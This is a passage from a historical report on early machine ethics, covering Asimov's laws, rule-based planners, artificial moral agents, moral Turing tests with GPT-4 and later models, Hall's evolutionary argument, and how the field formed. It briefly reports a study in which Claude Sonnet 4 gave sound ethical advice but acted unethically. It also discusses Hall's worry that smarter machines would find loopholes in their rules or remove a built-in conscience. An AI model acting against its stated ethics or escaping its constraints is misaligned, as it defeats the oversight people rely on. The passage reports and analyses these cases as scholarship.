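Clarke wrote that even the longer list of laws would not always produce the right behaviour, and that each addition makes the older problems worse. He concluded that Asimov's stories, taken together, disprove the idea they began with, and that it "is not possible to reliably constrain the behavior of robots" by giving them a set of rules.

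The failure of Asimov's laws in his stories doesn't show that every set of laws must fail, especially since he needed them to fail for his plots. Weld and Etzioni wrote a rule that does constrain a machine reliably, within their assumptions. The term "written to tape" has a single meaning inside the program, so the agent can't misread it. Their constraints also form an explicit list that a user can read and change, which partly addresses Clarke's worry that the values in most systems are scattered through the code and hard to replace.

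But another of Clarke's examples shows how much those assumptions exclude. Someone tells one robot to add a chemical to a glass of milk and tells another to serve the milk. The person who drinks it dies, although neither robot has knowingly broken a law. In the second robot's place, Weld and Etzioni's planner would also serve the milk, because it wouldn't know that the first robot had added the chemical. Clarke's conclusion is convincing for robots that live among people, who are always changing things without telling the robot.

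Clarke started with a question in machine ethics, but his practical advice was mostly about what people should do, which is computer ethics in this report's terms. He said professionals could use the laws as guidelines when they design and maintain systems, and legislators should settle in advance who is liable for harm. He also thought humans should make the decisions that nobody can reduce to a known procedure, though computers could gather and organize the material for them.

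### Where the judgement is made

*Computational Machine Ethics*, a recent survey of the later field, classifies work by the source of the ethics, the way the machine decides and the method of evaluation. Much the same questions separate the work of the 1990s:

| | Ethical input | Who makes the judgement | What the authors tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weld and Etzioni | Conditions to leave alone or put back | The user, beforehand | Running time, by mathematical analysis |
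| Truth-Teller | Coded reasons, relationships and principles | The reader, afterwards | Quality of the essays, by ethicists' grades |
| SIROCCO | A code of ethics and decided cases | The board in old cases, the engineer in new ones | Accuracy of retrieval |
| Clarke | Laws stated in ordinary language | Designers, professional bodies and legislators | No program; he used the stories as thought experiments |

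The timing of the judgement limits what each program can do. A softbot given constraints can clear a disk unattended, but it can protect only what its user thought to mention. Truth-Teller can show Victor a consideration he overlooked, but Victor has to be there to read it and decide for himself. A care robot alone with a patient would need to notice an unexpected consideration and also act on it, and none of these programs could do both.

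The tests also did not show whether a lawyer who had read the comparison with Terry would be more likely to be honest with his client, because the ethicists graded essays without watching anyone use them.

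## What was proposed in 2000 for artificial moral agents?

The programs of the 1990s left the hardest judgements to people. In 2000 Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser asked what a machine would need to make moral decisions itself. They called such a machine an "artificial moral agent", or AMA, in their paper *Prolegomena to Any Future Artificial Moral Agent*, which later writers on the subject have cited heavily.

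In *Morality and Artificial Intelligence*, Allen (2010) recalls that the paper began when an AI journal asked him for an article. Its topic, how to make a machine behave ethically, came from a leading AI researcher's list of topics on which philosophers could help. Allen was a philosopher of science and mind who worked mostly on animal cognition and had taken graduate courses in AI. He was not an ethicist, so he talked to Varner, a colleague who was, and Varner agreed to be a co-author.

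An artificial moral agent (AMA) is a machine designed to behave as a moral agent would. Allen compares "artificial" here to its use in "artificial sweetener", which is not sugar. In *Why Machine Ethics?*, Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006) postponed the question of whether a machine can be genuinely ethical and gave engineers the narrower task of making one act as if it were.

They thought the task could not wait for human-level AI, because machines were already making decisions that affect people. For example, Allen had driven from Texas nearly to the Pacific before he tried to buy petrol with a particular credit card. The company's computer flagged the purchase as suspicious and blocked it, and he had to telephone a human agent to get the card working again. The harm was minor, but a similar system could deny somebody an operation.

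### Disagreement about the standard

A good chess program is one that wins, but nobody has a comparable specification for moral behaviour. The moral theories that might supply one often lead to incompatible recommendations, or to none. Allen and colleagues ask, for example, whether a robot should rush to help a stranger if that delays its work for its owner. A robot with a utilitarian program would help whenever the stranger gained more than the owner lost. One with a program based on duties might treat the owner as having a special claim on its help. The manufacturer could also let the owner choose through a setting, but a selfish owner could then make the robot act selfishly.

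By 2010 Allen thought this disagreement was less of an obstacle than it looks, because philosophers are drawn to hard cases, where their theories give different answers. Utilitarians, Kantians, Christians and Buddhists all agree that it is wrong to stab the stranger in the next seat on a train. They can also agree that anyone we harm has a prima facie moral claim against us. Most machines that make harmful decisions can't take the harm into account, so applying even these shared principles would improve them. Allen conceded that people still disagree about what counts as harm and when it is acceptable to cause it, and a care robot would need answers to both questions when a patient refuses his pills.

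### A sum that never ends

Allen, Varner and Zinser asked whether a computer could carry out an ethical theory if everyone accepted it. Their main examples were Bentham's utilitarianism and Kant's categorical imperative. Gips had already complained that nobody knows how to measure well-being. Even with a perfect measure, utilitarianism would be difficult to compute because the consequences of an act have no natural end.

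Suppose the care robot is deciding whether to call the nurse about a missed pill. If it calls, this patient gets his medicine sooner and another patient waits longer for help. Suppose each of these effects leads to two more. For example, the first patient feels well enough to phone his daughter. The first step then has 2 effects, the second has 4, and step *n* has 2<sup>*n*</sup>. Step 33 has more than 8 billion. A computer that scores a billion effects a second would need more than 36 years for step 60 alone, and a computer a thousand times faster would get only about ten steps further in the same time.

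Even unlimited speed would not help, because there is no last step. The robot also cannot assume that the early steps give roughly the right answer. If the net effects of successive steps are +1, −2, +3, −4 and +5, the running totals are 1, −1, 2, −2 and 3. Calling the nurse looks right after one step, wrong after two and right again after three.

A programmer could make the sum manageable by giving later effects less weight. For example, each effect could count 0.4 times as much as an equal one a step earlier, with no single effect worth more than one point. Step *n* can then add at most 2<sup>*n*</sup> × 0.4<sup>*n*</sup>, or 0.8<sup>*n*</sup>, and all later steps together can add at most 4 × 0.8<sup>*n*</sup>. After 20 steps, which include about two million effects, the remaining steps can change the total by less than 0.05. The robot can stop as soon as one option is ahead by more than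 that.

But this shortcut changes the theory, because a death five steps away now counts about a hundredth as much as an immediate one. A utilitarian who counts everyone equally has no reason to accept that. A better reply is that the robot cannot predict whether the distant effects will be good or bad, so it can treat them as cancelling out and consider only the effects it can foresee. This is roughly what sensible people do. But the robot is then no longer summing all the consequences, and somebody has to decide how hard it should look for foreseeable ones while the patient is waiting.

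Kant's test requires a different kind of forecast, with no such sum. Suppose the robot considers telling a confused patient that his heart pill is a sweet. If its principle is "lie whenever it is useful", the lie fails the test for the same reason a false promise does. If the principle is "lie to confused patients about their pills", the lie might still work even if everyone told it, since the patients may never find out. The verdict depends on how the program words the principle and how well it can predict what people would believe.

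Allen and colleagues conclude from such problems that if no computer can carry out a moral theory, it is unclear how the theory can guide people, who calculate far more slowly. Many utilitarians answer that their theory defines which acts are right and was never meant as a method for choosing them. This defends the theory but still leaves the programmer without a method. The question is still discussed. In *On the computational complexity of ethics*, Stenseke (2024) asks why philosophers and machine ethicists should care about computational complexity, the study of how quickly the work needed to solve a problem grows as the problem gets larger.

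### Letting moral behaviour develop

Allen, Varner and Zinser also considered machines that acquire moral behaviour by learning or evolution, since people mostly become decent without calculating anything. A learning machine could adjust its conduct in response to approval and disapproval, much as a child does. An evolving population of programs could be selected for cooperation, as Danielson's later agents were.

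Allen and his later co-authors gave these strategies the names most of the field now uses. A top-down approach programs a stated moral theory into the machine, while a bottom-up approach lets moral behaviour develop by learning or evolution. Gips's weighted sum is top-down, and McCulloch's chess player is bottom-up. Allen says his first approach, asking whether Kant's or Bentham's theory could be computed, was called "top-down" only later, in a book he wrote with Wendell Wallach.

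A top-down program has its ethical commitments written in its rules and can cite them to explain its actions. Engineers might treat the rules as another set of constraints on the program. Allen and colleagues thought this could produce a "bounded morality", in which the program behaves inoffensively as long as it meets only situations its designers predicted. A bottom-up machine might cope better with surprises, but Allen and colleagues point out that learning to behave morally is unreliable in people. Many children with careful parents grow up to behave badly, and a manufacturer would have little reason to expect better results with robots.

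Allen came to favour combining duties, consequences and dispositions, with none always taking priority. In his view, an agent needs dispositions to react acceptably because nobody has time to compute every consequence. It can then use principles to evaluate its reactions and correct them for next time. This describes a thoughtful person fairly well, but it gives an engineer little help when the three conflict.

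The 2000 paper ends with a dilemma. A machine that behaves like a person will sometimes behave immorally, which people may not accept from a machine, but morally perfect behavior may be impossible to compute. Allen, Varner and Zinser still thought that building machines able to assess how their actions affect people and other sentient beings, and to act accordingly, might be the most important task facing AI designers.

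### The moral Turing test

Engineers need a way to tell whether they have built a moral agent, even if nobody can agree on a moral theory. Allen, Varner and Zinser considered using a moral version of the Turing test. In its simplest form, the conversation is only about morality, and the machine passes if judges cannot tell it from the person more often than they would by chance. The person in the test serves as the standard, so nobody has to define morality first.

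This form of the test rewards skill at talking about morality. A machine that argues well about honesty might still deceive its owner, and a kind person who can't explain why kindness matters might do badly on the test. So the paper suggested an alternative in which the judge reads paired descriptions of morally significant acts, one performed by a person and the other by a machine, with every clue to their identity removed. The machine again fails if judges identify it more often than they would by chance.

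Both forms are flawed because a machine can fail by behaving too well. If the person in the test sometimes breaks promises and the machine never does, judges may soon learn to spot the machine. A designer who wanted the machine to pass would have to make it break some promises.

The comparative version removes this incentive by having judges choose which of the two agents acts less morally. The machine passes if they don't choose it more often than they choose the person. It no longer matters whether they can identify the machine.

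### Objections to the test

The comparative version only partly answers the possible objection that imitating people means copying their faults. A machine no longer gains by copying faults, but it can pass with as many as the person it is compared with. Allen, Varner and Zinser acknowledged that a human standard might be too low for an AMA. The tester can raise the standard by choosing a better person, but that choice requires a view about what good conduct is, which the test was supposed to make unnecessary.

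Counting verdicts also ignores how serious each wrong is. Suppose judges compare a hundred pairs of acts and call the machine's act the worse one in only ten. The machine would pass easily, even if it was just slightly more polite than the person in the other ninety cases and left patients without heart medicine in those ten. The tester could require that the machine never be the worse one, which hardly any agent would manage, or could give serious wrongs more weight. Weighting would lead to the kind of dispute that Gips had run into with his formula.

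Another objection to the conversational form is that a machine can give persuasive answers without behaving well. Allen, Varner and Zinser's switch to descriptions of acts is a reasonable reply if the acts happened and the descriptions leave out nothing important. The objection is weaker for a machine that only gives advice, because the advice is its conduct. Even then, judges may prefer wrong advice because it is fluent.

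Philosophers still disagree about the idea. Bohn defended it in *The Moral Turing Test*, Diane Proudfoot contrasted it with Turing's own test in a 2024 article, and Bohn published a reply in 2025.

### Language models take the test

For more than twenty years the test was a thought experiment, because no machine could discuss morality well enough to take it. In *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024), Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues knew of no earlier systematic trial. They gave 68 students in an introductory philosophy course ten short scenarios, such as a man robbing a passer-by at gunpoint for drug money, and asked why each act was or was not wrong. They kept the best student answer for each scenario and had OpenAI's GPT-4 answer the same questions.

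Nearly 300 American adults then compared the answers in pairs, without knowing that a machine had written any of them. They rated GPT-4's reasoning higher on almost every measure, including virtue, intelligence and trustworthiness. Aharoni and colleagues next told the participants that a computer had written one answer in each pair, and the participants identified which one more often than chance. GPT-4 therefore passed the comparative test but failed the original one. Aharoni and colleagues suggest that its apparent superiority may have given it away, which is the problem the comparative version was designed to remove.

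Length may have been another clue. GPT-4's answers averaged 405 characters and the students' 324, even though the researchers had asked GPT-4 to be brief, and the extra length may also have made its reasoning look more thorough. On the robbery, the student wrote that the man had hurt an innocent person, and GPT-4's answer added the victim's right to safety and the cycle of addiction. Both answers condemned the robbery, so a preference for GPT-4's wording is weak evidence of better moral judgement.

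Aharoni and colleagues also describe the comparative test as asking which answers are *more* moral, whereas Allen, Varner and Zinser asked which agent is *less* moral. The questions are equivalent if judges must choose one of two, but a judge looking for the worse agent may pay more attention to faults. One serious fault in a machine that acts can matter more than many small merits.

A philosophy student is also easy to outperform. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds* describes a harder test, in which Dillion and colleagues compared GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, with the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes the *New York Times* column "The Ethicist". Nine hundred people rated advice on 50 dilemmas and found the model's more morally correct, trustworthy, thoughtful and accurate than Appiah's, with no significant difference in nuance.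 *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) describes the model's advantage as slight. The result is still striking because Appiah gives this kind of advice for a living. But the raters were not ethicists, and the study measured how good the advice seemed to them.

Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, explain why that distinction matters by comparing morality with mathematics. A program that perfectly predicted how people answer arithmetic questions would reproduce their mistakes, so nobody would call it good at arithmetic. They therefore asked about five separate skills instead of overall quality, and used six models from different companies.

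In the first experiment, the models and 22 members of the public answered questions about 12 cases from earlier research. The researchers chose the best human answer to each case, and 590 other people compared the answers in pairs. The table lists the models whose answers did significantly better than the human ones.

| Skill | Models rated above the human answers |
|---|---|
| Spotting the morally relevant features | GPT-4o, o1, DeepSeek V3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
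| Judging how much each feature matters | GPT-4o, o1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
| Explaining why it matters | GPT-4o |
| Reaching a clear conclusion | Llama 3.3 |
| Noticing what further information is needed | DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.3, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash |

The models won 13 of the 30 comparisons and lost none, and the other 17 showed no significant difference. The margins were small. With the largest, GPT-4o's lead in spotting relevant features, a judge would prefer its answer to the human one about 58% of the time.

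Those cases came from published papers, so they may have been in the models' training data. They also contained hardly any irrelevant details. For the second experiment, Kilov and colleagues wrote 12 new scenarios that hid the relevant facts among irrelevant ones, and added professional philosophers to the comparison. Several of the models did significantly worse than people at identifying what was morally relevant in these scenarios.

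This matters for a care robot, which isn't told when it faces a dilemma. It has to notice that the patient's breathing has changed while the television is on and the daughter is talking about her holiday. McLaren and Ashley's Truth-Teller depended on people to pick out the relevant facts beforehand, and a tidy test case likewise gives a language model facts that someone has already selected. All six models date from 2024 or early 2025, and much more capable ones have replaced them, so the result is more useful for designing tests than for judging current models.

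None of these experiments tested conduct, which the second form of the moral Turing test requires. In Kutasov and colleagues' experiments, Claude Sonnet 4 could give good ethical advice and still act unethically, so testing only its advice would have missed the problem.

### Hall's evolutionary argument

J. Storrs Hall, whom Michael Anderson credited with the term "machine ethics", expected in *Ethics for Machines* (2000) that computers would become as intelligent as people and soon afterwards much more so. Humans would then be the "lower-order creatures" and would depend on the machines' morals. Allen was more cautious about the pace. In *The Future of Moral Machines* (2011), he still thought that "friendly" AI would need considerable scientific progress on several fronts.

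Hall thought it would be useless to program machines with special instructions to look after us, because machines cleverer than we are would find loopholes or reprogram themselves. They would need an ethics as valuable to them as to us. To find one, Hall asked where human ethics came from.

He argued that people have an instinct for learning moral codes, much like their instinct for learning languages. Children absorb the code of the society around them without studying its principles. Codes differ, as languages do, and change over time. A code spreads when the society that follows it grows, conquers its neighbours or gives them a reason to copy it.

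Hall wrote that "the codes are smarter than the people are". For example, suppose a village has a custom against fishing its lake in spring, when the fish breed. Each family would eat better if it broke the custom. Twenty years later the village still has fish while its neighbours' lakes are empty, so the neighbours adopt the custom or leave. By following the custom, the villagers benefit from a fact about fish that none of them knows.

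This avoids the endless calculation of consequences. Nobody has to work out the distant effects of fishing in spring, because generations of villages have in effect run the experiment. Hall's theory therefore combines two standard families of ethical theory. People follow the rules regardless of results, as deontologists recommend, but the rules survive because of their results. The theory also made him suspicious of reformers who want to replace inherited rules with calculation, since he thought people usually begin by adjusting the rules to suit themselves. He allowed that computer simulations might one day help as "moral instrumentation".

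Machines could evolve consciences in the same way, but Hall did not want to wait while many societies of AIs rose and destroyed themselves. He wanted people to understand their own moral sense well enough to build something like it into machines beforehand. He expected intelligent machines to see why they needed a conscience and to be grateful for it. He argued that if people could build machines morally better than themselves, they had a duty to do so.

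Hall's argument explains well why a successful society's rules deserve some respect, but it is much weaker at explaining which rules are right. He measures a code partly by how numerous and militarily powerful its followers become, and he concedes that codes that allowed slavery were viable. McCulloch's self-taught chess player had a similar weakness.

The fishing custom also shows a gap in Hall's case for trusting evolved or copied consciences. It protects the fish only because the villagers eat them. Similarly, a code that helped machines live with one another would protect people only if the machines needed people for something. Hall believed that codes tend to become more inclusive because groups that merge gain trade and security, but only when competition for resources is not too strong. Machines far more capable than we are might gain little from trading with us and might want the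 same land and energy. His proposal to build in a conscience before machines become that capable is therefore the sounder part of the essay, though it doesn't explain how to stop a cleverer machine from removing the conscience.

### Accountable without a mind

Hall dealt with consciousness briefly, saying it didn't matter for his purposes. Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders developed a similar idea into a theory in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004). They defended what they called "mind-less morality", the view that something can be a moral agent without free will, feelings or any mental states.

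On their account, an agent is interactive, autonomous and adaptable. It is interactive if it and its surroundings act on each other, autonomous if it can change its state without an outside stimulus, and adaptable if experience can change the rules by which it changes state. Whether something has these properties depends on the "level of abstraction", the set of features that an observer considers.

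For example, a patient sees a care robot answer him, start conversations on its own and change its reminders as it learns his habits. At this level the robot is an agent. An engineer with access to the code sees a fixed procedure that updates stored numbers, and at that level the robot isn't adaptable, so it isn't an agent. Floridi and Sanders would ask which level suits the purpose, rather than call either observer mistaken.

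An agent is a moral agent if its actions can do moral good or evil. Floridi and Sanders suggested judging it by a threshold on what observers can measure. If a hospital decides that a robot may never let a patient miss two doses of heart medicine in a row without telling a nurse, the robot is good as long as all its actions stay within that limit and evil if any of them breaks it. The threshold makes the verdict easy to check, but people do all the moral reasoning when they choose the threshold.

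Himma, in *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency*, starts from a narrower idea of agency, in which agents are intentional beings that perform acts. People and dogs are agents in this sense. A tree is not, because its leaves don't grow as a result of any act of the tree. Floridi and Sanders would reply that observers can see what a robot does but can only guess at its intentions. That is a good reason to leave intentions out of a safety inspection, but a weaker reason to leave them out of the concept of a moral agent, since people ordinarily distinguish a nurse who harms a patient by accident from one who means to.

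Floridi and Sanders kept some of this distinction by separating accountability from responsibility. An agent is accountable for an evil if it is the source. It is responsible, and so deserves blame, only if it had intentions and understood what it had done. A robot could therefore be accountable without being responsible. They also wrote that people could respond to an accountable program by monitoring and modifying it, disconnecting it from other systems, or deleting it without keeping a backup.

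As with Bechtel's view, one worry is that this shifts responsibility away from people. Allen heard the same objection from people who said that merely calling machines "agents" helps their makers escape responsibility. Strictly, Floridi and Sanders's theory doesn't excuse the makers, because if a machine is accountable but not responsible, all the blame stays with people. But in ordinary English "accountable" means having to answer for something, so if a hospital announced that its robot was accountable for a death, many people would probably think the matter was closed.

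Allen took the worry seriously but thought the phrase "artificial moral agent" might have the opposite effect because it sounds slightly wrong. He hoped this would remind users not to overestimate the machine. He offered no evidence that it would, and a phrase stops sounding wrong once people have heard it often enough.

The best argument for Floridi and Sanders's vocabulary comes from cases in which nobody seems to be at fault. Allen and colleagues note that hundreds of engineers, often in different companies, may contribute to one machine, and that perhaps none of them can predict how the whole will behave. If such a machine harms a patient, investigators who look only for a guilty person may find none and stop. Floridi and Sanders's approach lets them conclude that the machine did something morally wrong and has to be changed. They could reach the same practical result by calling the machine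 defective, as they would a lift that fell. Either way, to decide who compensates the patient, they still have to examine the roles of the people who built the machine, sold it and put it on the ward.

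## Did the early authors build on one another?

The early authors mostly did not build on one another. Good cited McCulloch, and Philipps responded directly to Danielson, but there are few other known links between the early works on moral machines. More of the authors cited Asimov than cited one another.

Guarini suggests that one sign scattered papers have become a field is that their authors cite each other and take each other's work further. Another is that people hold conferences on the subject. Citation alone doesn't satisfy the first sign, because an author can cite a predecessor in passing and then start from scratch. Building on a predecessor means using the earlier result, repairing it or arguing against it.

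### What the reference lists contain

The table covers the main works up to 2004. The second column includes only earlier works on moral machines, so Asimov's stories and general philosophy are in the third. "Partly" means the entry rests on the work's text or on another author's account of it, so the full list may be longer.

| Work | Earlier works on moral machines cited | Other sources used | List checked? |
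|---|---|---|---|
| McCulloch (1952) | None | McCulloch's own papers, Ashby, Turing, von Neumann, Wiener | Nearly all |
| Versényi (1974) | – | – | No |
| Good (1982) | McCulloch | Asimov | Partly |
| LaChat (1986) | None known | Asimov, Firth, Ross | Partly |
| Waldrop (1987) | None known | Carbonell | Partly |
| Khan (1991) | – | – | No |
| Adams-Webber and Ford (1991) | – | – | No |
| Gips (1991) | Khan, Adams-Webber and Ford | Asimov, Gert, Ross, Churchland | Yes |
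| Danielson (1992) | None known | Gauthier, McClennen, Axelrod, Howard | Partly |
| Clarke (1993–94) | None known | Asimov | Partly |
| Weld and Etzioni (1994) | None known | Asimov | Partly |
| Philipps (1994) | Danielson | Gauthier, Axelrod | Partly |
| McLaren and Ashley (1995) | None known | Bok, Strong | Partly |
| Allen, Varner and Zinser (2000) | – | – | No |
| Hall (2000) | None known | Kurzweil, Moravec, Minsky | Partly |
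| McLaren (2003) | – | – | No |
| Floridi and Sanders (2004) | – | – | No |
| Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2004) | – | – | No |

Only McCulloch's and Gips's reference lists are complete enough to establish that a work is missing from them. McCulloch was the first of these authors and had little to cite. More than 20 of his 30 or so references are papers he wrote or co-wrote, and most of the others are about computation, information or feedback.

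Gips's paper is a better test, because at least five earlier texts existed by 1991: McCulloch's, Versényi's, Good's, LaChat's and Waldrop's. The manuscript lists 11 works, none of them among these five. The version reprinted in a 2011 anthology lists 16. The additions include books by the philosophers Robert Nozick and Derek Parfit and two collections on computers and the law, but none of the five. The longer list also omits Danielson's book, although somebody must have revised the list after that book came out, because it includes 1995 publication details for Khan's paper.

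Gips may still have heard of the others, since authors leave out works they know, especially in a short and openly speculative workshop paper. His text is better evidence than his reference list that he had not. He called Adams-Webber and Ford's program the first actual system he had heard of, and described the whole approach as a new field. If he had read Good's chapter or Waldrop's article, he would probably have mentioned it there.

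With Waldrop the missing citations mean much less, because journalists seldom cite their predecessors as academics do.

The citations that do exist also vary in how much influence they suggest. Gips cited Khan's paper and Adams-Webber and Ford's because they were at the same workshop as his, and he gave each one sentence. Good's citation of McCulloch may reflect real influence, since both wanted a machine to learn ethics from what others do. But Good started from a different kind of machine and did not develop McCulloch's design.

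### Why citing Asimov is not enough

At least five works in the table discuss or cite Asimov: Good's, LaChat's, Gips's, Clarke's, and Weld and Etzioni's. Asimov gave their authors a common reference point, but they could respond to him without reading one another. LaChat complained that the First Law combines two duties, Gips that the laws suit slaves, and Clarke that their terms are ambiguous, an argument that does not depend on LaChat's or Gips's.

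Later authors repeated earlier objections to Asimov rather than building on them. Clarke did not start from LaChat's objection and ask whether better wording could meet it, as he would have in a research tradition. Moor worried that robots would roam the world preventing harm, which LaChat had already raised as an objection. Moor may have known LaChat's article, so the repetition is only weak evidence of isolation, but it suggests that nobody was keeping track of which objections others had already made.

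### The exception around Danielson

One group does meet Guarini's standard. Danielson revised Gauthier's constrained maximizer, Gauthier objected to the result, and Danielson answered him. Philipps then attacked that answer and proposed a way to breed new rules. Each step depends on the one before it, so readers need to know Gauthier's work to understand Philipps's.

But these authors were continuing a different tradition, and none of them was trying to work out what a care robot should do when a patient refuses medication. Danielson sided with Gauthier and with Edward McClennen, another philosopher who wanted to extend the theory of rational choice to include moral constraint. Their question goes back to Hobbes, and the computer gave them a new way to test answers. Philipps extended the work to law, where he had been using the phrase "artificial law" since 1989.

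McLaren and Ashley's work was cumulative too, but they were extending their own research, using what they had learned with Truth-Teller to develop SIROCCO. McLaren joined the wider discussion at the 2005 symposium, with a paper that drew lessons for machine ethics from the two programs.

Guarini explains the early isolation by saying that authors before this century had little or no past work to build on. But some work did exist by the time Gips spoke in Florida. Good's chapter had been in print for nine years, in a series that AI researchers read, and *AI Magazine* had published LaChat and Waldrop. Earlier work was scarce, but the authors also made very little use of it.

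### The same pattern in writing about AI rights

Similarly, Harris found that researchers on a related subject, whether people owe AIs moral consideration or legal rights, often seemed unaware of colleagues with overlapping interests.

Harris began with publications from an earlier systematic keyword search. The next steps were to follow the reference lists of the important ones to older works, use Google Scholar to find later works that cited them, and sort the results into streams such as animal ethics, law and machine ethics. Harris also searched the full text of 270 of the original 294 publications for particular names and phrases.

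Lawrence Solum's 1992 essay on whether an AI could become a legal person is one of the clearest cases of an early author not building on others. Solum cited none of six earlier discussions that Harris found, the oldest from 1981. Two years later, the lawyer Curtis Karnow proposed a legal status for "electronic personalities" without citing Solum.

Harris found that LaChat, who also belongs to the history of machine ethics, cited many works on ethics but apparently no academic work specifically on the moral consideration of AIs. Yet the lawyer Marshal Willick had written about legal rights for computers in *AI Magazine* in 1983, three years before the same magazine published LaChat. If LaChat missed that article, specialized journals and unfamiliar vocabulary can't fully explain why early authors overlooked one another's work.

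The word counts also resemble the table above:

| Search term | Publications containing it, out of 270 |
|---|---|
| Asimov | 71 |
| "Machine ethics" | 70 |
| Solum | 27 |
| "Ethics for Machines" (Hall's title) | 8 |
| LaChat | 5 |
| Willick | 4 |

Harris counted words and did not check each result by hand, so a publication could be included for mentioning Asimov once in passing, but the gap between 71 and 5 is too large for that to matter much.

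One exception was a 1988 article in which Phil McNally and Sohail Inayatullah quoted at length from a 1981 article on AI's legal future by the political scientist Sam Lehman-Wilzig. Both articles appeared in the journal *Futures*.

Harris inferred unawareness mainly from missing citations, so the caution that applies to Gips applies here too, and the word "seemed" is appropriate. The selection was also informal, without strict rules for inclusion. Following citations probably makes the literature look more connected than it was, because it leads easily from one connected paper to the next but rarely to a paper that cites nobody relevant and that nobody cites. A keyword search can find such a paper only if its author used the expected words.

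Some neglected works gained readers later. Other authors had cited Lehman-Wilzig's article only seven times before 2007, but 78 times by the time of Harris's count. A citation from 2015 shows that somebody eventually found the article useful, but not that it helped to start the discussion.

### How the line of precursors came together

The links become easier to trace after 2000. In 2004 Anderson, Anderson and Armen referred to "what has been called machine ethics", a phrase that Harris quotes. They evidently knew that somebody had used the name before, and Michael Anderson reportedly credited Hall. By 2006 the philosopher David Gunkel was citing both Hall's essay and the 2004 paper. This is the kind of literature Guarini had in mind, but it cited little earlier work. When the Andersons summed up the 2005 symposium in print, only two of their 13 references, Asimov's "The Bicentennial Man"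 and Allen, Varner and Zinser's "Prolegomena", were older than the meeting.

The 2011 anthology *Machine Ethics* went back further. Anderson and Anderson put together 31 chapters, at least four of which have titles from before 2005:

- **Gips**, "Towards the Ethical Robot"
- **Clarke**, "Asimov's Laws of Robotics"
- **Hall**, "Ethics for Machines"
- **Floridi**, "On the Morality of Artificial Agents", the title of his 2004 article with Sanders

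The book also has chapters by Danielson, Allen and McLaren, but these are later work. Danielson's chapter is about a computer system that helps people discuss ethical questions, and Allen's is "Why Machine Ethics?" rather than the "Prolegomena". McCulloch, Versényi, Good, LaChat, Waldrop, Khan, and Weld and Etzioni have no chapters.

Anderson and Anderson called Gips's article "seminal". That may be a fair judgement of its quality, since it sets out most of the later options in a few pages. To show that it was influential, we would need evidence that later writers started from it. Allen's account of how the "Prolegomena" began does not mention Gips, though Allen could still have read Gips while writing it.

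The order of the chapters also makes the history look more connected. Gips's rejection of Asimov's laws comes first, followed by Clarke's long analysis of them and Susan Leigh Anderson's argument that they are unacceptable, so a reader could easily take the three for one continuing debate. Anderson was responding to earlier critics of the laws, but there is no known sign that Clarke was responding to Gips.

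Later surveys added Waldrop and Danielson as starting points, largely because each had supplied a name. In *Clockwork Courage*, Okamoto credits "artificial morality" to Danielson's 1992 book but dates research on putting morality into robots to the late 1990s, several years later. Other writers list Danielson among researchers who programmed ethical rules into agents from the top down, which leaves out the tournament he used to find out which rules would win.

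These histories can mention an author as famous as McCulloch and still omit his relevant work. In the 2021 interview with Anderson and colleagues, the interviewers asked whether machine ethics belongs to the tradition, running from Hobbes to Turing and beyond, that treats thought as calculation. They included McCulloch in that tradition and cited his 1943 paper with Walter Pitts on networks of nerve cells, but in this question they did not cite his talk on ethical robots, which is much closer to the Andersons' subject. Michael Anderson replied that it was "a bit of a stretch" from machines that behave ethically to the view that all thought is calculation.

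The anthology's editors had no duty to write a complete history, but their choices affect which early ideas later readers will encounter. The book includes Gips's weighted sum but omits McCulloch's circular preferences, Good's plan for learning ethics from examples, and Weld and Etzioni's planner, which was one of the few early proposals with an algorithm.

The 2011 anthology also left out Adams-Webber and Ford's paper, as the 1991 workshop's book had. Gips, who had not built a program, became the workshop's best-known contributor to machine ethics. Adams-Webber and Ford had built one, but it is now known mainly from an entry in his reference list.

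## Why did no field form before the mid-2000s?

Good, Waldrop and Gips each suggested working out how to build ethical machines, but very few researchers took up the suggestion. People began to hold meetings on the subject between 2002 and 2005, in Germany, Italy and the United States. Several explanations for the delay are plausible, but some fit the dates much better than others.

### What changed between 2002 and 2005

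In 2002 George Lasker invited Iva Smit to chair a workshop at the conference on systems research and cybernetics he organized in Baden-Baden, Germany. Smit was a Dutch consultant with a doctorate in psychology who designed AI systems for decision-making. The workshop covered the cognitive, emotional and ethical sides of decisions made by people and by AI. It met again in later years, and Wendell Wallach of Yale's bioethics centre co-chaired it several times.

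The participants over those years included Colin Allen, Michael and Susan Leigh Anderson, Bernard Stahl, Steve Torrance, Miranda Mowbray and Nick Bostrom. It is unclear who came in which year, so it is also unclear whether the Andersons met Allen there before they published on machine ethics. The meetings probably led to one collaboration, between Allen, Smit and Wallach. They wrote a paper for the 2005 symposium and then *Why Machine Ethics?*, in which they thank both Andersons for their help and encouragement.

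In Italy, the roboticist Gianmarco Veruggio coined the word "roboethics" in 2002 and officially proposed it in January 2004 at a symposium in Sanremo. His School of Robotics organized the symposium with a laboratory in Pisa and a theological institute in Rome. In the interview *Ethical and societal guidelines for Robotics* (Veruggio and Operto, 2010), Veruggio recalls that the word was then in no encyclopedia and could not be found on Google. *Roboethics* (Veruggio, 2010) reports that the symposium also proposed a technical committee on the subject for engineers, and that a large robotics conference in Barcelona featured roboethics prominently the next year.

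Roboethics was mainly about the people who build and use robots, so it was closer to computer ethics than to machine ethics. Veruggio later used a separate term, "robot ethics", for the ethics programmed into the robot itself.

The Andersons started from AI. Their paper with Chris Armen, *Towards Machine Ethics* (2004), appeared at an AAAI workshop in San Jose on a different topic, how groups of software agents organize themselves. Anderson and colleagues write that the project's original aims were to show that autonomous systems can behave in ethically significant ways long before they are fully developed, that ethics can be represented and computed, and that ethical principles can guide what such systems do.

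The same three people chaired the symposium on machine ethics in Arlington, Virginia, in November 2005. The contents page from AAAI (2005) lists 19 papers and a preface. In their own paper, the Andersons and Armen implemented two ethical theories. One was Bentham's utilitarianism, for which the program scores each possible action by adding up, over everyone affected,

intensity × duration × probability.

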